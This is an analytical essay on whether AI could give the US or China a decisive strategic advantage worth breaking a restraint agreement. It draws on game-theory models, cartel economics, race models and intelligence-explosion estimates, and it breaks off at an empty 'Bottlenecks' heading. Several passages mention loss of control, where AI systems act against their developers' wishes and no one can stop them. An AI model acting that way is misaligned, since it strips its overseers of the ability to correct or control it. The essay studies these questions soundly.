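# Whether AI offers any decisive strategic advantage worth defecting for

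## What is a decisive advantage in AI, and why does it matter to an agreement to hold back?

Most proposals to hold back the development of artificial intelligence (AI) depend on an agreement between the United States and China, where companies build most of the world's strongest systems. Suppose each government has stopped the training of more capable models on condition that the other does the same, and in the second year officials in one capital come to believe that their researchers are a few months from a breakthrough. Whether they keep the agreement will depend in part on what they think the breakthrough is worth. If it would bring lasting power over the other country, cheating could seem worth a great deal of risk. If the other country would have the same technology within a year, and would have to concede nothing in the meantime, cheating would gain them a short lead and lose them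 the agreement. Researchers disagree about whether AI could give a country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority so great that its holder could dominate every rival.

In this example, the two governments have promised each other restraint, which means that each keeps its AI development below what it could do as long as its rival does the same. Defection means breaking restraint, openly or in secret, to get ahead. The prize is what a successful defector gains beyond what continued mutual restraint would have given it. The temptation is the expected gain from defecting now minus the expected loss from the rival's response.

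No such agreement exists, though the United States and China have begun talking. In September 2026 they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). In November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how that will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

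Detailed plans for something stronger exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a halt led by the United States and China, with checks to assure each party that the others run no secret projects. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation and not a prediction, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They would move nearly all compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI, into sites that both sides can audit.

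### More than a lead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom defines it as a "level of technological and other advantages" that is "sufficient to enable" an actor "to achieve complete world domination". People who urge the United States to race for advanced AI seldom use the phrase, but Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that they mean the same thing by "robust military superiority" or a "decisive economic and military advantage". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the advantage as the ability to use AI to take control over others, for instance by overwhelming them militarily.

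The threshold for a decisive advantage is high, and it changes over time. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that purpose today. The entry also distinguishes domination from destruction. Russia and the United States can destroy each other, but neither can dominate the other, because an attacker would have to survive retaliation.

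Ordinary military superiority falls well short of the definition. Mateusz cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the stronger side by every measure failed to install or keep the government it wanted. These examples support the point only up to a point, because American forces did topple the governments in Kabul and Baghdad within weeks, but could not replace them with lasting ones without unacceptable losses. A state that breaks an AI agreement might only want to shut down its rival's AI programme and make sure the rival could not hit back. That would still be very hard to do to a nuclear power, but it is a different task from governing one. Commercial superiority falls even further short of the definition. American companies have sold better models than their Chinese competitors for years without giving Washington the power to dictate terms to Beijing.

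A temporary lead is easily confused with a decisive advantage, because every decisive advantage would begin as one. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026), of the American research organisation RAND Corporation, uses "first-mover advantage" for an initial lead that lasts a limited time. A decisive economic advantage is a state of competition in which an early lead reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. Better AI spreads further through the economy, wider use yields experience and income, the income pays for more hardware, and the gap widens. The test for such a state is whether the gap is growing or shrinking, and whether the follower could do anything to reverse it, since being ahead is not evidence of it. Sytsma adds that a country could have the capacity to dominate others without wanting to, and that it could have reached that position from a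 modest start, without the sudden leap in capability that Bostrom's term usually suggests.

A model by the economist Li Gan shows how much depends on the use of a lead. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) imagines a 36-month pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. In one run, the follower cheats from the first day while the leader stays paused throughout. The follower passes the leader's level after 12 months and stays ahead for two years or more. Yet the leader, restarting on schedule, is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. This is because the follower has nobody left to copy once it is ahead, and its own research runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's pace. Gan states that calling the follower's lead decisive requires a further assumption that a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because its holder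 can use it before either side reaches the end point. The figures describe a scenario and do not measure either real country, but the need for that assumption does not depend on them.

### The argument from breakout

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave the best-known argument that an agreement to hold back could not last. He made it in a 2024 essay, one of the two that, by Mateusz's account, did most to spread the idea of racing for a decisive advantage. Governments will take the dangers of superintelligence seriously only when they also grasp its power, he reasons, and by then each will believe that falling months behind could mean falling behind for good. He calls "breakout" "too easy", because a state that secretly began a crash programme could gain a huge edge. Every state would know this, so fear of being cheated would push even unambitious states to cheat.

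Aschenbrenner thinks a freeze on AI near superintelligence would resemble an agreement to keep no nuclear warheads at all. Such an agreement would be far more fragile than the arms control of the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their arsenals but kept thousands of warheads each. Neither could have escaped retaliation by secretly building more, but in a world without warheads, the first state to build some would outmatch everyone else. He therefore advises the United States to build a healthy lead first, of perhaps two years, and to offer its rivals terms once they can see that they have lost.

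"Too easy" combines two claims, that a secret programme could get far before anyone stopped it and that completing it would bring a decisive advantage. Inspection bears on the first. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI Futures Project's plan, reports its estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A project running on the missing 1.5 per cent would then need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Alexander adds that this reassurance fails once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous model, because anyone could then hide the machines. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that if each side can check the other's compliance almost in real time, a cheat has to complete its decisive act extremely quickly, perhaps in hours. Aschenbrenner's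 conclusion therefore depends on a fast or well-hidden breakout as well as an enormous prize.

Other critics doubt that there is a decisive advantage to win. The writer Dan Wang observes that Chinese laboratories trail American ones, though not by years, and sees no obvious reason why the United States would keep a monopoly on superintelligence when it could not keep one on the atomic bomb. Proponents of the normal-technology view add that the speed of AI's effects depends on how fast people and organisations change, however capable the systems become.

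The atomic bomb supports the sceptics' case less than it seems to. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen quotes Wang with approval but notes that who built the bomb first mattered a great deal in the Second World War, which would have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had got it first. Coming second, third or fourth seems to have mattered less in the Cold War. A lead of a few years mattered most to a state that was already at war and prepared to use the bomb.

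### What a defector has to believe

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, reconstruct the reasoning of people who expect the first developer of superintelligence to dominate everyone else. For a state that is thinking of breaking an agreement, that reasoning comes to an argument with four premises:

1. Breaking out gives the defector's AI a large lead over everyone else's.
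2. No rival catches up before the defector can use the lead.
3. The defector can turn the lead into power that its rivals cannot resist.
4. The defector keeps control of its own AI throughout.

If all of these are true, defection wins a decisive strategic advantage.

The case for a large lead depends on the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff would take months, and a slow one many years. People who expect a fast takeoff usually imagine an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI, so each gain speeds up the next. Amadori and colleagues describe believers in dominance as concluding that any gap between the leader and the rest could then only grow. A six-month lead would then mean an immense difference in capability. In a slow takeoff, the same lead might separate two successive versions of one company's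 product.

Catch-up means that a rival reaches the leader's capability through copying, theft or its own work. Copying is easiest when developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can run. A secret project would release nothing, so a defector might reasonably expect to keep its lead for longer than today's companies keep theirs, at least until a spy gained access. Amadori and colleagues treat the large lead and the failure of catch-up together, but one can occur without the other, because a lead may be very large and still not last long enough to use.

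How long a lead must last to be useful depends on what the defector means to do with it. Some uses require adoption, the spread of a capability from the laboratory into a country's firms, government and armed forces, while a cyberattack might require only the model and a small team. Amadori and colleagues list the possibilities that believers in dominance have in mind, including cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, missile defences good enough to undermine mutual assured destruction, huge coordinated swarms of drones, and automated industry with explosive growth in output. Most of these are forecasts about weapons that nobody has built yet.

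A defector could also lose control of its AI systems, meaning that they act against their developers' wishes and no one can stop them. The defector would then have no advantage. Amadori and colleagues find that people who expect dominance and people who expect human extinction largely agree about how fast and how far AI will advance, and disagree chiefly about whether developers will keep control of it. Secret defection probably makes control harder to keep, since a programme that is rushing and hiding from inspectors has less time for testing and fewer outsiders to notice a fault.

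The argument needs every premise, so if any one is false, there is no decisive prize. Suppose an adviser gives each of the four premises a 70 per cent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true. The chance that all four are true is then about 24 per cent. These figures are invented, and the premises are not independent. A faster takeoff makes a large lead more likely and catch-up less likely, and it may well make control harder too. Still, the conclusion can be unlikely even when each premise is plausible.

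The consequences of failure also vary. A defector whose rivals catch up, or whose lead turns out to be useless against them, has had only a temporary advantage and is now in a race. It may still have gained something, such as a stronger negotiating position or better odds in a war that would badly damage it even if it won. By contrast, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, class loss of control as a public cost, one that threatens both the developer and its rival.

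### By force or by wealth

Power that rivals cannot resist might be military or economic, and evidence about one is poor evidence about the other. A military advantage would have to overcome second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. A rival that keeps this ability can threaten unacceptable damage to any state that tries to dominate it, even if its own AI is far behind. The defector would therefore need a way to disable the rival's weapons or stop them in flight, and would have to trust that method without a full rehearsal.

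One route to a decisive advantage is faster economic growth. Alexander considers a case in which the American economy grows by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese by 100 per cent. If the two started equal, the American economy would be about nine times the size of the Chinese after ten years, and Alexander concludes that America could then easily crush its rival. That conclusion needs further argument, because Russia's nuclear warheads still deter America even though Russia's economy is less than a tenth of the size of America's at market exchange rates.

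The two routes also suit different kinds of defector. Growth on that scale requires years of AI use in factories and offices, which inspectors could hardly miss, so the economic route suits a state that leaves the agreement openly. A secret project would more likely seek a quick military advantage. But the economic route requires less advanced technology. In Sytsma's model, a lead can compound into economic dominance without an intelligence explosion, so a slow takeoff could rule out a sudden military victory while leaving economic dominance possible.

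## How does the size of the prize change the temptation to defect?

A defector has to weigh a gain now against losses later, whether it hopes to win by force or by growth. Game theorists study this trade-off with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice many times and each can respond to what the other did earlier. In the harshest response, called a grim trigger, a player cooperates until the other side cheats once and then never cooperates again.

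Suppose that cheating brings an extra g in the period when it happens, and that the rival's response costs the cheat L in every later period. Governments usually care less about later periods than about the present one, so let a payoff next period count for a fraction δ, the discount factor, of the same payoff today. A payoff two periods away counts for δ², and so on, which makes the whole stream of later losses worth Lδ/(1 − δ) today. Neither side gains by cheating first if

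g ≤ Lδ/(1 − δ).

Suppose each country gets 3 per period under mutual restraint and 2 in a race, and a country that cheats while the other holds back gets 4 for one period before a race begins. Cheating then gains 1 at once and loses 1 in every later period. With a discount factor of 0.9, those losses add up to 9, so restraint holds easily, and it would hold for any discount factor of at least one half. Even if slow inspections let the cheat collect 4 for six periods, the later losses (5.3 in present value) would still outweigh the gains (4.7), but a seventh period would make cheating worthwhile.

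Meeting the condition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If two countries each expect the other to race, both will race, because holding back alone is usually the worst position.

### Cartels in a boom

The stakes in this example never change, but the worry with AI is that they would jump as a breakthrough came near. Economists have studied a similar problem in cartels, whose members also have to keep a bargain that no court will enforce. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, found that the temptation to undercut a cartel is often greater when demand is high.

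The working paper *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984) explains why firms are more tempted to cheat on a cartel in a boom. Suppose three firms share a market at the monopoly price. A firm that cuts its price slightly takes all the customers, so for one period it earns almost three times its usual profit. The others then charge the competitive price from then on, and the cheating firm loses its share of all future cartel profits. If demand moves at random from one period to the next, a boom today doesn't predict demand tomorrow, so this loss is the same size in a boom as in a slump, but the gain from cheating grows with current demand. Suppose each firm's share is worth 10 in an ordinary period and 30 in a boom, and its future cartel profits are worth 50. Cheating then gains about 20 in an ordinary period, which is less than the firm would lose,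 and about 60 in a boom, which is more.

The cartel can still survive if its members anticipate the temptation and cut the boom price until each earns 25. Cheating then gains only 50 and is no longer worthwhile. Rotemberg and Saloner consider this consistent with the behaviour of American railways in the 1880s, car makers in the 1950s and cement producers, whose prices tended to fall when the economy did well.

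Parties to an AI agreement could in principle do something similar by letting both sides build somewhat stronger systems as a breakthrough approached, so that a cheater would gain a smaller lead over its rival. This requires an agreement that can permit intermediate levels of capability. Rotemberg and Saloner also consider cartels that can charge only the full monopoly price or the competitive one. Members of such a cartel know that the monopoly price cannot survive a boom, and this expectation brings about its collapse. A treaty that allows nothing between a complete halt and an open race would have the same problem.

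The result also depends on the assumption that demand is random from period to period. Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, instead assume that firms expect demand to rise and fall over a business cycle. The gain from cheating is still greatest in a boom, but firms find it hardest to collude in a recession because they have little future profit to lose. At the same level of demand, prices are lower when demand is falling than when it is rising. *Collusion over the Business Cycle* (1997) reaches the compatible conclusion that the highest prices a cartel can sustain may rise in booms if growth tends to persist, and fall in booms if it tends to reverse.

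The temptation to defect does not necessarily peak when a breakthrough is near, because it also depends on what governments would lose by cheating. They have a great deal to lose if they expect their agreement to outlast the breakthrough and expect to share in the benefits afterwards. If they expect it to collapse within two years whatever they do, they have little to lose and might cheat for a modest gain.

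Punishing a defector also takes capacity. According to *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle*, when firms' capacities are small enough, rising demand can reduce the loss from cheating, because firms then earn more even while they are punishing each other. A country without the chips or staff to restart its AI programme quickly would have a similar problem, since its threat to resume racing would do little to deter others from defecting.

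### When winning cancels the punishment

A firm that undercuts its cartel in a boom has to face the same competitors the next month, but if a state won a decisive strategic advantage, its rivals would by definition be unable to retaliate effectively. The prize therefore affects both sides of the condition for restraint, by raising the gain from cheating and giving the cheat a chance of escaping the penalty.

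The agreement game in Gan's paper is the extreme case, because a successful breakout is final. The rival has no later round in which to punish it, so deterrence depends entirely on catching the cheat in time. Gan compares this with an older argument by the economists Garfinkel and Skaperdas that two sides may fight without any misunderstanding between them, because an advantage won today also brings benefits later.

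In Gan's main example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of inspections, an unanswered breakout is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1.0. A country caught cheating in time ends up in the race, so it stands to gain 0.7 if it succeeds and lose 1.5 if it fails. A 32 per cent chance of being caught is enough to deter it. But inspections get more expensive as the pause goes on. Because compute keeps growing, a secret programme that starts later reaches the frontier faster, and inspectors have less time to find it. After month 18.9, inspections would cost more than cooperation is worth.

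All of these values depend on how much a government cares about what Gan calls strategic control. Gan gives it a weight of 4, compared with 1 for everything else a country gains by surviving, and states that no evidence guides either number. With everything else unchanged, raising the 4 to 8 in Gan's formulas means that inspectors must catch half of all cheats in time instead of about a third, and that cooperation stops being worthwhile around month 11. Lowering it to 2 makes a breakout worth no more than cooperation, even if nobody is watching.

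The prize is also harder to win if a secret programme needs a bigger lead to gain a decisive advantage. In Gan's analysis of two equally capable countries, no affordable level of inspection can support an agreement if a lead of six months' worth of progress is enough. If it takes 12 months' worth, the agreement can last until month 12.4, and if it takes 18 months' worth, until month 22.8. A government that thinks a short lead would be worthless has less reason to cheat and less reason to fear that its rival will.

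### A toy example

An example with invented numbers shows how the chance and value of winning combine. As before, a country receives 3 per period for mutual restraint, 2 per period for a race, and 4 once for defecting, with a discount factor of 0.9. The defector now also has a chance q of winning a position that pays it w per period forever and that no punishment can affect. If it fails to win, both countries race.

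Permanent restraint is worth 3/(1 − 0.9), or 30. Defection is worth 4 now plus 9 times whatever the defector can expect per period afterwards. Restraint therefore holds if

4 + 9 × (qw + 2(1 − q)) ≤ 30,

which simplifies to q(w − 2) ≤ 0.89.

If winning pays 10 per period, more than three times as much as restraint, the agreement breaks once the chance of winning passes about 11 per cent. If winning pays 4, the agreement survives until the chance passes about 44 per cent. If it pays 2.8, better than a race but slightly worse than restraint, the agreement never breaks, because even certain victory would not be worth defecting for. A permanent prize only slightly better than restraint would still tempt a party that was nearly sure of winning it.

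The chance of winning will probably change over time. Several years before a breakthrough, a secret programme has almost no chance of finishing before the rival notices and responds, but a few months before, it may have a good one. The table shows how the temptation to defect, defined here as the value of defecting minus the value of restraint, changes as that chance rises.

| Chance of winning | Winning pays 10 | Winning pays 4 | Winning pays 2.8 |
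|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −6.6 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| 10% | −0.8 | −6.2 | −7.3 |
| 20% | 6.4 | −4.4 | −6.6 |
| 40% | 20.8 | −0.8 | −5.1 |
| 60% | 35.2 | 2.8 | −3.7 |

The temptation to defect rises sharply as the breakthrough approaches with the large prize, but with the smallest prize it rises slowly and stays negative. If the winner got no more than it would get in a race, the temptation would stay at −8 however close the breakthrough was. The familiar warning that states will be most tempted just before a breakthrough therefore depends on an assumption about the size of the prize.

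Patience does little to deter defection when the prize is permanent. In an ordinary repeated game, governments that care enough about the future can sustain almost any bargain, because they give great weight to future punishment. But they give just as much weight to a permanent prize. If winning is worth 10 per period, a government with a discount factor of 0.9 would defect once its chance of winning passed 11 per cent. For a government that valued the distant future almost as highly as the present, the threshold would rise only to 12.5 per cent.

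The point about recessions applies here, so these limits are also too generous if governments can see the peak coming. The figure of 30 assumes that restraint lasts for ever. Suppose instead that each period carries a one-in-ten chance of a breakthrough so close that both sides abandon the agreement and race. Restraint is then worth only about 25, and with winning worth 10 the agreement breaks at a 4.5 per cent chance of victory. If both sides know that the collapse will come in the next period, restraint is worth 21 and defection at least 22, even for a defector with no chance of winning. Each would then cheat now, which gives both a reason to cheat in the period before, and so on back to the start. An agreement can therefore fail long before anyone could win, because both governments expect that someone eventually could.

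### Models of the AI race

The toy model leaves out the fate of the loser and the danger that the winner's AI escapes its control. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal publication 2016) includes both. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. A team can go faster by skimping on safety, but the more it skimps, the more likely its project is to end in disaster if it wins. A safe win is worth 1 and a disaster 0. Seeing another team win safely is worth 1 minus enmity, which runs from 0, where nobody minds who wins, to 1, where losing is as bad as a disaster.

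Enmity measures the gap between winning and losing, so it represents the size of the prize. If two teams' skill can vary as widely as their caution, and neither knows how good either of them is, then at full enmity each takes half of the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. At half that enmity, both take every precaution and the chance is zero. If the teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent at full enmity and 42 per cent at half. In that case, the leading team can take every precaution only if it is so far ahead that its rival has no reason to skip any, and the lower the enmity, the smaller the lead it needs.

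Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose once and have no agreement to break, so these numbers describe how recklessly rivals would race and not whether they would stop racing. Roussel and colleagues put the choice between racing and stopping at the centre. Two states each decide whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence. A state that pauses takes every precaution, while one that races is more likely to win but, if it does, faces a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. Four variables then determine what is rational:

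- the capability gap, meaning how far the stronger state is ahead;
- the winner's advantage, from 0, where a safe loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything;
- the cost of losing control of the AI, as a multiple of the value of a safe win;
- technological uncertainty, which in practice determines how much a lead or a sprint improves a state's odds.

Different values lead to four strategic worlds. In "Safe Harmony" both states pause. In "Preemption" both race, even if they recognise that the race will probably end badly. In "Trust" each would pause if it were confident that the other would too. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the real race this way. In "Subversion" the leader pauses out of fear of catastrophe, and the laggard races to take advantage of the pause.

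Roussel and colleagues compare a winner's advantage of 1 with one of 0.7. I apply the formulas in their appendix to two evenly matched states at the lower level of uncertainty. If the advantage is 1, a state will join a mutual pause only if it thinks losing control would be at least 1.59 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If the advantage is 0.7, the threshold drops to 0.81. A government that weighs the two outcomes equally would therefore race in the first case and could agree to pause in the second.

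Even with a smaller prize, a state would still need to trust its rival. A state pauses regardless of what the other does only if losing control is at least 8.86 times as bad as winning is good, or 5.91 times with the smaller advantage. Below that threshold but above a lower one, each state pauses only if it expects the other to. A smaller prize mostly moves the two states from a race they cannot escape to one they could escape with enough confidence in each other. This is an improvement because inspections can provide that confidence, whereas they cannot change how much a government values winning.

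A state that is behind is harder to hold to a pause, because it has little chance of winning unless it sprints. If the gap is 0.2, which gives the leader an 88 per cent chance of winning when both states behave alike, the laggard will join a pause only if the harm from losing control exceeds 3.56. With the smaller prize, that threshold falls to 2.19. The leader has little to gain by sprinting, so it would pause at any level of harm, provided the laggard did too.

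Uncertainty matters about as much as the prize. Doubling uncertainty while leaving the winner's advantage at 1 lowers the first boundary for equal states from 1.59 to 0.76. Roussel and colleagues interpret uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their equations one of the two states always builds it, even if both pause. Their moratorium is therefore closer to a slow, careful race than to a halt. The states also choose only once, so neither can punish the other later.

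The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) adds time to the prisoner's dilemma. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to reach AGI receives A, the second receives B, and if either has accelerated, both bear a shared loss c. If only one accelerates, the other still comes first with probability x, which is below one half.

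Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and costs c. If the gain is larger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If the cost is larger, mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable, and the problem is to settle on caution, which is better for both. For example, if the cautious country would still win one time in five, mutual caution is stable only when the shared cost exceeds 30 per cent of the difference in value between coming first and coming second.

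In the version with many rounds, AGI may arrive in any round, and its arrival ends the game. Until then, the countries collect ordinary returns from their existing AI. If each country keeps to one pace throughout, the net gain from accelerating has a ninth of the weight of those ordinary returns when AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in a round, and equal weight when the chance is 50 per cent. The prize therefore matters more as AGI gets closer, much as it did in the toy model when the chance of winning rose, but so does the shared cost, c. If c is larger than the prize, caution becomes more attractive as AGI approaches, and temptation dips where it would otherwise reach a dangerous peak.

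Abraham and colleagues also let the countries use a grim trigger. The threat works well when AGI is unlikely in any given round and many rounds of ordinary returns are at stake, but badly near the end, because a defector that reaches AGI in the same round no longer has to fear retaliation. By contrast, a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), found that repeating the game made competition between the United States and China worse, as did adding "wonder weapons" or the option of striking first, although the cumulative risk of a catastrophe could create conditions for cooperation.

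Each of these models assumes the size of the prize. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI will be extremely powerful. Roussel and colleagues choose their values for the winner's advantage, and the open letters, polls and summits they cite as signs of change concern the perceived harm of losing control. In Abraham and colleagues' model, A combines the benefits of inventing AGI and of using it, though they acknowledge that the United States may be concentrating on invention and China on use. The models can therefore show that a smaller prize makes restraint easier, but not how large the prize is. Even a small prize would not guarantee restraint, since Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that firms competing for ordinary profits will race only if the risk of disaster is low.

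*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure how much the contest itself contributes to catastrophe risk, though for companies rather than states. It compares three racing laboratories with the same three under a common limit on research. Removing the contest for commercial leadership closes more than 90 per cent of the gap in risk between the two cases, or 69 per cent if racing is less dangerous to begin with. The result depends partly on an assumed racing speed, because Gan did not observe how much moving faster improves a laboratory's odds of winning and instead chose the value that would make the laboratories race at that speed.

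Abraham and colleagues assume that racing improves a country's position, but they allow that a second mover might benefit so much from the first mover's work that it ended up ahead. The difference between coming first and coming second, A − B in their formula, would then be negative, and a government that understood this would want its rival to go first.

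## Could a lead of a few months become overwhelming?

The main reason to expect a very large advantage is that AI may come to do most of the work of improving AI. If a programme was six months ahead of its rival and its research ran ten times faster during those six months, it would have systems that the rival would need years to build without the same speed-up.

The mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed every human at such work could design a better machine, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Ord (2026) writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the loop can begin well before AI is that capable. Companies already use AI to write code for new systems and run experiments, although people still do much of the work.

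### How AI research could speed itself up

Much of the recent analysis is about software, which here includes algorithms, training data and ways of getting more out of a trained model. A company can run better software on chips it already owns, whereas better chips need new designs and sometimes new factories. Suppose a company trains AI that can replace its researchers and runs as many copies as its chips allow. The copies find ways to get the same performance from less computing. The company can then run more copies, or more capable ones, on the same chips, and these look for the next improvement.

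Each round is faster than the last only if the growing workforce makes up for two things that slow research. The easiest improvements come first, and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. The balance depends on r, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1. If r is 1.2, doubling the effort multiplies efficiency by 2.3. The same hardware can then run 2.3 times as many AI researchers, so the next doubling takes less time. If r is 0.7, doubling the effort multiplies efficiency by only 1.6. The workforce then grows too slowly to make up for the harder problems, and each doubling takes longer than the last.

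Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that the returns to software research could be high enough for this to happen. Davidson and Tom Houlden extended the work in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and think it about 60 per cent likely that progress would accelerate once AI had taken over the research. In their model, the time needed for each doubling of efficiency is the previous doubling time multiplied by

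2^(p(1/r − 1)),

where p measures how much extra researchers add when they work in parallel. Suppose p is 0.5. Each doubling then takes 6 per cent less time than the last at the median value of r, 22 per cent less at the top of the range and 68 per cent more at the bottom. The estimates therefore allow for both a runaway process and one that soon fizzles out.

The first jump in speed matters as much as the feedback that follows it. Forethought considers replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. It estimates that software progress would then be 2 to 32 times faster than in the early 2020s, with a median of 8. At the median, a tenfold increase in labour only about doubles the speed, partly because the researchers would share a fixed supply of chips for experiments.

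Software cannot improve for ever, so the model also lowers r with every doubling until r reaches zero at a ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings to the ceiling. With p at 0.5, research would never go more than about 35 per cent faster than it did just after the first jump, even with the ceiling at the top of Forethought's range. On these middle values, most of the speed-up in an "explosion" comes from that first jump.

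Forethought estimates a chance of about 60 per cent that software improvements alone would compress at least three years of overall AI progress into one year or less, and about 20 per cent that they would compress at least ten. For compression into four months or less, the chances are about 40 per cent for three years of progress and 10 per cent for ten. Three years separated GPT-2, which wrote passable paragraphs, from ChatGPT. Thirty years of progress in one year would require enormous efficiency gains or a major change in how AI works.

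Davidson and Houlden warn readers not to trust the exact numbers. A critic commenting on the LessWrong version, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, went further, pointing out that half the inputs to one of the main estimates were guesses by five laboratory employees and that readers might mistake the formal presentation for evidence. The criticism seems fair, and the model is most useful for showing which assumptions produce a very large lead.

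### What six months would be worth

Suppose two countries follow the same path, one six months behind the other, and each country's research becomes ten times faster when its AI reaches a certain level. When the leader reaches that level, it is ahead by half a year of progress at the old pace. When the follower reaches it six months later, the leader is ahead by five years of progress at the old pace. The gap in capability is ten times larger, even though the follower will still need only six months to get where the leader is now.

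The gap, in years of progress at the old pace, is the lead in calendar time multiplied by how many times faster progress has become, provided the faster pace lasts at least as long as the lead.

| Calendar lead | Research 3 times faster | 10 times faster | 30 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| 3 months | 9 months | 2.5 years | 7.5 years |
| 6 months | 1.5 years | 5 years | 15 years |
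| 12 months | 3 years | 10 years | 30 years |

The gap can look even larger in effective compute, which counts better software as extra computing power. Forethought estimates that the effective compute used to develop AI has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, a half-year lead means about 3 times as much effective compute, and a five-year lead means 100,000 times as much. But effective compute is an input to AI systems and does not measure what they can do to a rival.

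A ceiling on software progress would eventually close the gap. Forethought estimates that the ceiling is 6 to 16 years away at the recent pace of progress. A leader working at ten times that pace would reach it in 7 to 19 months, and the follower would reach it six months later. At the low end of the range, the follower would be a full five years of progress behind for only about five weeks before it began to catch up. The leader would then have to rely on more or better chips, or would need to have used its advantage already.

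A government that breaks an agreement to hold back could get a longer lead in calendar time than this, because its rival has stopped and has to notice the breach before it can restart. But Forethought's estimates describe a leading developer with all its research chips. A hidden project would have far fewer chips and progress very slowly, so even a tenfold speed-up might leave it no faster than an ordinary laboratory today. The AI Futures Project's estimate that a secret programme would need more than a decade is based on this shortage of chips.

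### Would a gradual takeoff be enough?

In 2019 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a lead could become decisive even without a sudden explosion. He imagined AI development as something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that during and after the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in technology could have conquered them. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. No country got 30 years ahead, because spies and entrepreneurs had decades to carry ideas out of a whole economy. With progress 10 to 100 times faster, the lead required would shrink to between three years and about four months. Leads of that length are common in technology, and a single company might keep its secrets for long enough.

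Kokotajlo later withdrew a key step of this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a field produces 10 new ideas a year and its leader has 30 ideas nobody else has, which puts it three years ahead. If the field speeds up to 100 new ideas a year and shares them all, those 30 ideas give the leader a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, it would need 300 ideas nobody else has.

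He compares rival projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind when both reach full speed. If nine-tenths of the first car's acceleration instead came from a strong wind that pushed both cars equally, the distance would grow only a little and the gap in seconds would shrink greatly.

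The calculation that turned six months into five years assumes that each country's research speeds up only when its own AI is good enough. If the leading companies sell the same AI that speeds up their research, or publish what it discovers, their rivals speed up too, and the leader's advantage could stay close to half a year of progress at the old pace. Kokotajlo's review concludes that a takeoff spread across many developers makes a decisive advantage less likely. He still thought that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead.

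His correction applies less to a state that secretly breaks a halt. Other countries would be publishing little, so neither the defector nor its rival would get much help from outside research. Most of the defector's new ideas would be its own, and it would share none of them. The shortage of chips is a greater problem for such a project than the spread of ideas, at least until spies discover the project.

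### Bottlenecks

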